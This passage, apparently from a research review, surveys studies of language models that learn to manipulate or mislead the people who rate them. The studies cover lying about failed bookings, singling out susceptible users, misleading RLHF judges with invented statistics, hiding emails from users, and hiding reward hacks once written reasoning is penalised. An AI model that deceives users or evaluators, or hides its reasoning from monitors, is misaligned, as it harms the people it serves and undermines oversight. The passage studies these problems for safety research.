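| A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to discourage the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
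| A user asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Strong agreement | To agree with extreme opinions |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment shows that a simple training method quickly produces this behaviour, even in a model with safety training meant to prevent it. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward the behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such users are.

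Only two of the tasks clearly require the model to change anything about the user. The users with harmful plans or strong political opinions already wanted what the model gave them. Blocking the reward that comes from changes in the user would therefore not remove the model's reward for agreeing with these users.

In the booking task, the rating depends on what the user believes. A path-specific objective that scored every reply as if the user knew about the error would remove the gain from lying. In the advice task, the reward comes a step later and depends on what the user does. MONA would stop that later rating from reinforcing the advice, though an overseer who liked the advice could still approve it. Williams and colleagues tested none of these methods.

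### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Williams and colleagues also ran versions of that task in which only some users with harmful plans rewarded encouragement and the rest preferred sound advice, since it's unrealistic to assume that every such user would reward encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their plans, while it advised everyone else appropriately. The users' background descriptions included hints about who was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without them.

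A calculation shows why so few users are enough. Suppose a reply earns 1 if the user likes it and 0 otherwise. Giving everyone sound advice earns 0.98 on average, and encouraging everyone earns 0.02. A model that can tell the users apart earns 1. The gain is only 0.02, but nothing in the ratings offsets it, and a developer who watches only averages would barely notice it.

Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) didn't reveal the problem either. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored the same on these tests as before.

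Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters have some protection that users lack. A model usually has no information about the particular rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Some designers want to limit a model's information about its overseer deliberately, and more strictly. This protection is missing when an assistant stores information about its user or works with one overseer for months.

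### Human judges and wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual two-stage training with a reward model.

In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. In a second task, a model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human evaluations to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed two easy tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

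They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers, allowing three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, allowing ten minutes per program. The judges earned more for being right. The last column of the table covers only cases that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
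| Questions, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became hardly any more accurate. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing when there are only two answers to choose from. Judges who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so the judges weren't making less effort.

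The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics, selected quotations and internally consistent arguments. Its programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on writing their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the judge wrote but 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled judges far less often when it was wrong. This suggests the flawed reward caused most of the problem.

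These judges took no part in the training, and the rewards stayed fixed throughout, so no path ran from the judges' beliefs to the model's reward. The path test would therefore find no incentive to influence the judges. The models misled them anyway, because the rewards shared some of the judges' weaknesses.

### Rating an answer after seeing its consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a language model simulates what happens after a conversation and the evaluator sees the outcome before giving a rating. Seeing the outcome first can change the rating. For example, a user who has just been told that a booking succeeded may be pleased, but would give a very different rating after learning at the airport that it had failed.

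Their main example is a shopping assistant. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant can see the specifications of the three products. Buying nothing is worth 0 and buying an unsuitable product is worth −1. Buying a suitable product is worth the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one is worth 1.

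Write s for the state of the world and z for the customer's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the expected utility of what the customer then does. The two kinds of feedback estimate

- immediate feedback: the average of EU(s, z) over the states the customer believes possible
- hindsight feedback: the average of EU(s, z) over states drawn from a simulator that hasn't read the conversation.

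The assistant affects z, and so what the customer buys, under both kinds of feedback, but it can affect which states go into the average only under immediate feedback. Suppose it falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, and the customer believes this with 90% confidence and buys the cheapest one described that way. The purchase scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 under immediate feedback and −1 under hindsight feedback. If none of the products is suitable, an honest assistant gets 0 for a customer who buys nothing, so honesty scores higher than lying under hindsight feedback.

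Liang and colleagues trained one assistant on each kind of feedback and tested both in a study with 200 people. Ratings are out of 5, and the regret rate measures how often buyers chose to return the product.

| Training feedback | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

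People rated both assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

The human participants in this study tested the assistants but didn't train them. During training, a larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback. Hindsight feedback didn't require a very good simulator. In a separate comparison with a smaller assistant, true utility was −0.71 with immediate feedback, 0.18 with hindsight from the large simulator, and 0.12 with hindsight from the assistant's own model.

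### How hindsight differs from counterfactual feedback

Counterfactual feedback replaces the influenced overseer's verdict with the one they would have given under a baseline policy, whereas RLHS still uses the influenced overseer's verdict but replaces their guess about the outcome. RLHS is closer to a path-specific objective that prevents the assistant's message from affecting the rating through the customer's expectations, but still lets it affect the rating through what the customer decides to do.

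Because RLHS keeps that second route, it can reward legitimate persuasion. In the earlier case of the unsafe plan, the full report scores highest and the selective report lowest if the simulator shows what the plan would do and the overseer rates the result accurately. None of the formal definitions compared there reliably favoured the full report.

The ranking depends on a simulator that can identify the plan as unsafe. In the shopping task, the researchers had written every product's specifications, so the simulator had the facts it needed. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events are harder to simulate.

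Even with hindsight, an evaluator whom the assistant has manipulated can make at least two kinds of mistake. First, they may not see what they missed. In the human study, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, but people who didn't buy anything learned nothing further. With feedback like this, an assistant could talk a customer out of a good purchase without losing any approval. The booking chatbot's tendency to discourage trips would be equally hard to detect.

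Second, the conversation may have changed what the evaluator values, and RLHS corrects only false expectations about outcomes. Bob, once converted, would still approve of the conspiracy theories after seeing the consequences, so hindsight ratings have the same weakness as the "final reward" objective.

RLHS also conflicts with MONA. MONA relies on the overseer's forecast because training on outcomes can reinforce tricks that nobody notices, while RLHS relies on outcomes because the assistant can distort the forecast. The safer choice depends on whether forecasts or outcomes are harder for the assistant to corrupt, and no experiment described here compares the methods directly.

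Researchers have applied MONA and a formal definition of deception to language models. But none of the studies in this section trained a language model on any of the formal conditions using human feedback. RLHS, which comes closest, also used simulated feedback.

### How researchers measure manipulation now

Recent evaluations test models that developers have already trained. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. Others read cards that favoured one option.

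The researchers define manipulation as influence that circumvents or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers facts and reasons that the person can examine. The formal definitions mostly concern what an agent gains by changing someone, or how much that person changes. This informal definition concerns how the influence works, so it can permit a true warning even if it changes someone's mind completely.

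But somebody has to decide whether a given message bypasses reasoning. The researchers had a language model look for eight signs:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- hostility towards another group
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity.

The selective report on the safety tests could fit the definition, because it misrepresents the evidence, but it needn't show any of these signs.

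The model had the same kind of hidden goal in two versions of the experiment. In the first, it was instructed to use manipulative techniques, and in the second, it was instructed not to deceive people or invent information. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies showed at least one sign of manipulation in the first version, compared with 8.8% in the second. Yet the two versions often changed the minds of similar numbers of people. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in the intended direction.

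Both versions were generally more persuasive than the cards on investments, but less consistently on policy. On health, the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing beliefs less often than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the use of manipulative techniques separately from their effects. They call the measure of effects *persuasive* efficacy, because it counts every change of mind in the intended direction, even if a good argument caused it.

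### Scores that depend on the task

A model's manipulation score in one kind of task may be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six models through 13,590 scenarios. Their definition of manipulation, based on the DeepMind one, covers distorting, withholding or structuring information in ways that undermine informed decisions.

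Six models were ranked from most to least manipulative in each of five tasks, under instructions that permitted manipulation. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The model that shifted opinions most when arguing for false claims in debates was the least misleading when selling products. Each correlation is imprecise because there were only six models, but the average gives no sign of a general tendency to manipulate.

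The tasks also apply the definition through very different measures. A seller counts as manipulative if it gives false or misleading answers about a product. A game about a shared fund measures how little the model contributes, which can reflect selfishness as much as manipulation.

In their sixth task, the model sorts a user's emails while hidden instructions give it an incentive not to pass on messages about a certain topic. Of the six tasks, this is the closest to manipulating an overseer, because the model controls what the user gets to see. The researchers measured how much more often it hid important messages on that topic than it misdirected others. When the instructions permitted manipulation, the difference exceeded 25 percentage points for four of the six models. The Claude model hid almost nothing under any instructions.

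Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 1,000 conversations each. Drawing on the 2023 review by Carroll and colleagues, they define manipulation as covert influence that bypasses or interferes with someone's deliberation to serve the manipulator's goal. GPT-4o played the user and also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro and three Chinese models had average total scores above 30. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable, so capability alone doesn't determine the result.

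In all three studies, the researchers gave models instructions or goals that could encourage manipulation. The results show that models from the first half of 2026 can manipulate people or simulated users in such conditions, but not how much of this comes from training on human feedback. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) places harmful manipulation under misuse, alongside cyberattacks and weapons, and covers loss of control separately. Tests of misuse fit cases where someone directs a model to manipulate the public, but a model that has learned to mislead the people rating it can do so without anyone directing it to.

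### Training against manipulation that someone has detected

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to stop their chatbots from learning harmful behaviour. The first was to mix in ordinary safety training data. Even when this made up 75% of the total, it did little to stop the models from encouraging harmful plans. But it improved their scores on the standard tests, so they looked safer than they were.

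They then had GPT-4o-mini read the training conversations and veto any it considered harmful. This helped in several tasks but not reliably. The booking chatbot no longer learned to lie that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage the trip instead, with replies such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" A judge can recognise a false statement about a booking more easily than a misleading remark about the weather.

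In the tasks about harmful plans and political opinions, the veto model recognised most of the bad replies, but the chatbot still learned to behave badly from borderline conversations that passed the veto. This resembles the result in REALab, where an agent trained against a tampering detector learned to tamper in small steps. None of the four versions of the veto was clearly the best, including the one that used rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid.

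CogManip's results may show the same effect. In 13,000 conversations, the judge never found a model flatly denying facts or doubling down on a false claim, but it often found subtler strategies, such as obscuring the issue. Yue and colleagues suggest that safety training heavily penalises open forms of manipulation and leaves the subtle ones. They didn't test this by training a model, and flat denial may simply have been of little use to some models.

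A related weakness is that detectors that read a model's internal activity may catch misbehaviour that researchers trained in deliberately but miss misbehaviour that arises from ordinary training. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that was almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than chance on the model that had learned to mislead judges through ordinary training.

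### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can look for manipulation there too. They could penalise a model whenever its reasoning includes a plan to mislead someone, but the model may learn to stop writing such plans down while still carrying them out.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the accompanying safety report. During training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from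 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention its hacks less often. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, and it concerns shortcuts in tasks, not the manipulation of people. At the end of the run with visible reasoning, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so its reasoning had become less informative but was still useful.

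The result also matters for measuring manipulation, because the judge in CogManip reads each model's private reasoning as well as its replies. A developer who penalised suspicious reasoning could lower a model's score without changing what the user sees.

Reasoning that is never penalised in training may still be dishonest. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on user feedback without training their reasoning, then asked one of them to reason privately before replying. The chatbot sometimes showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users, but it almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user, even when it had to misread the user's situation to do so.
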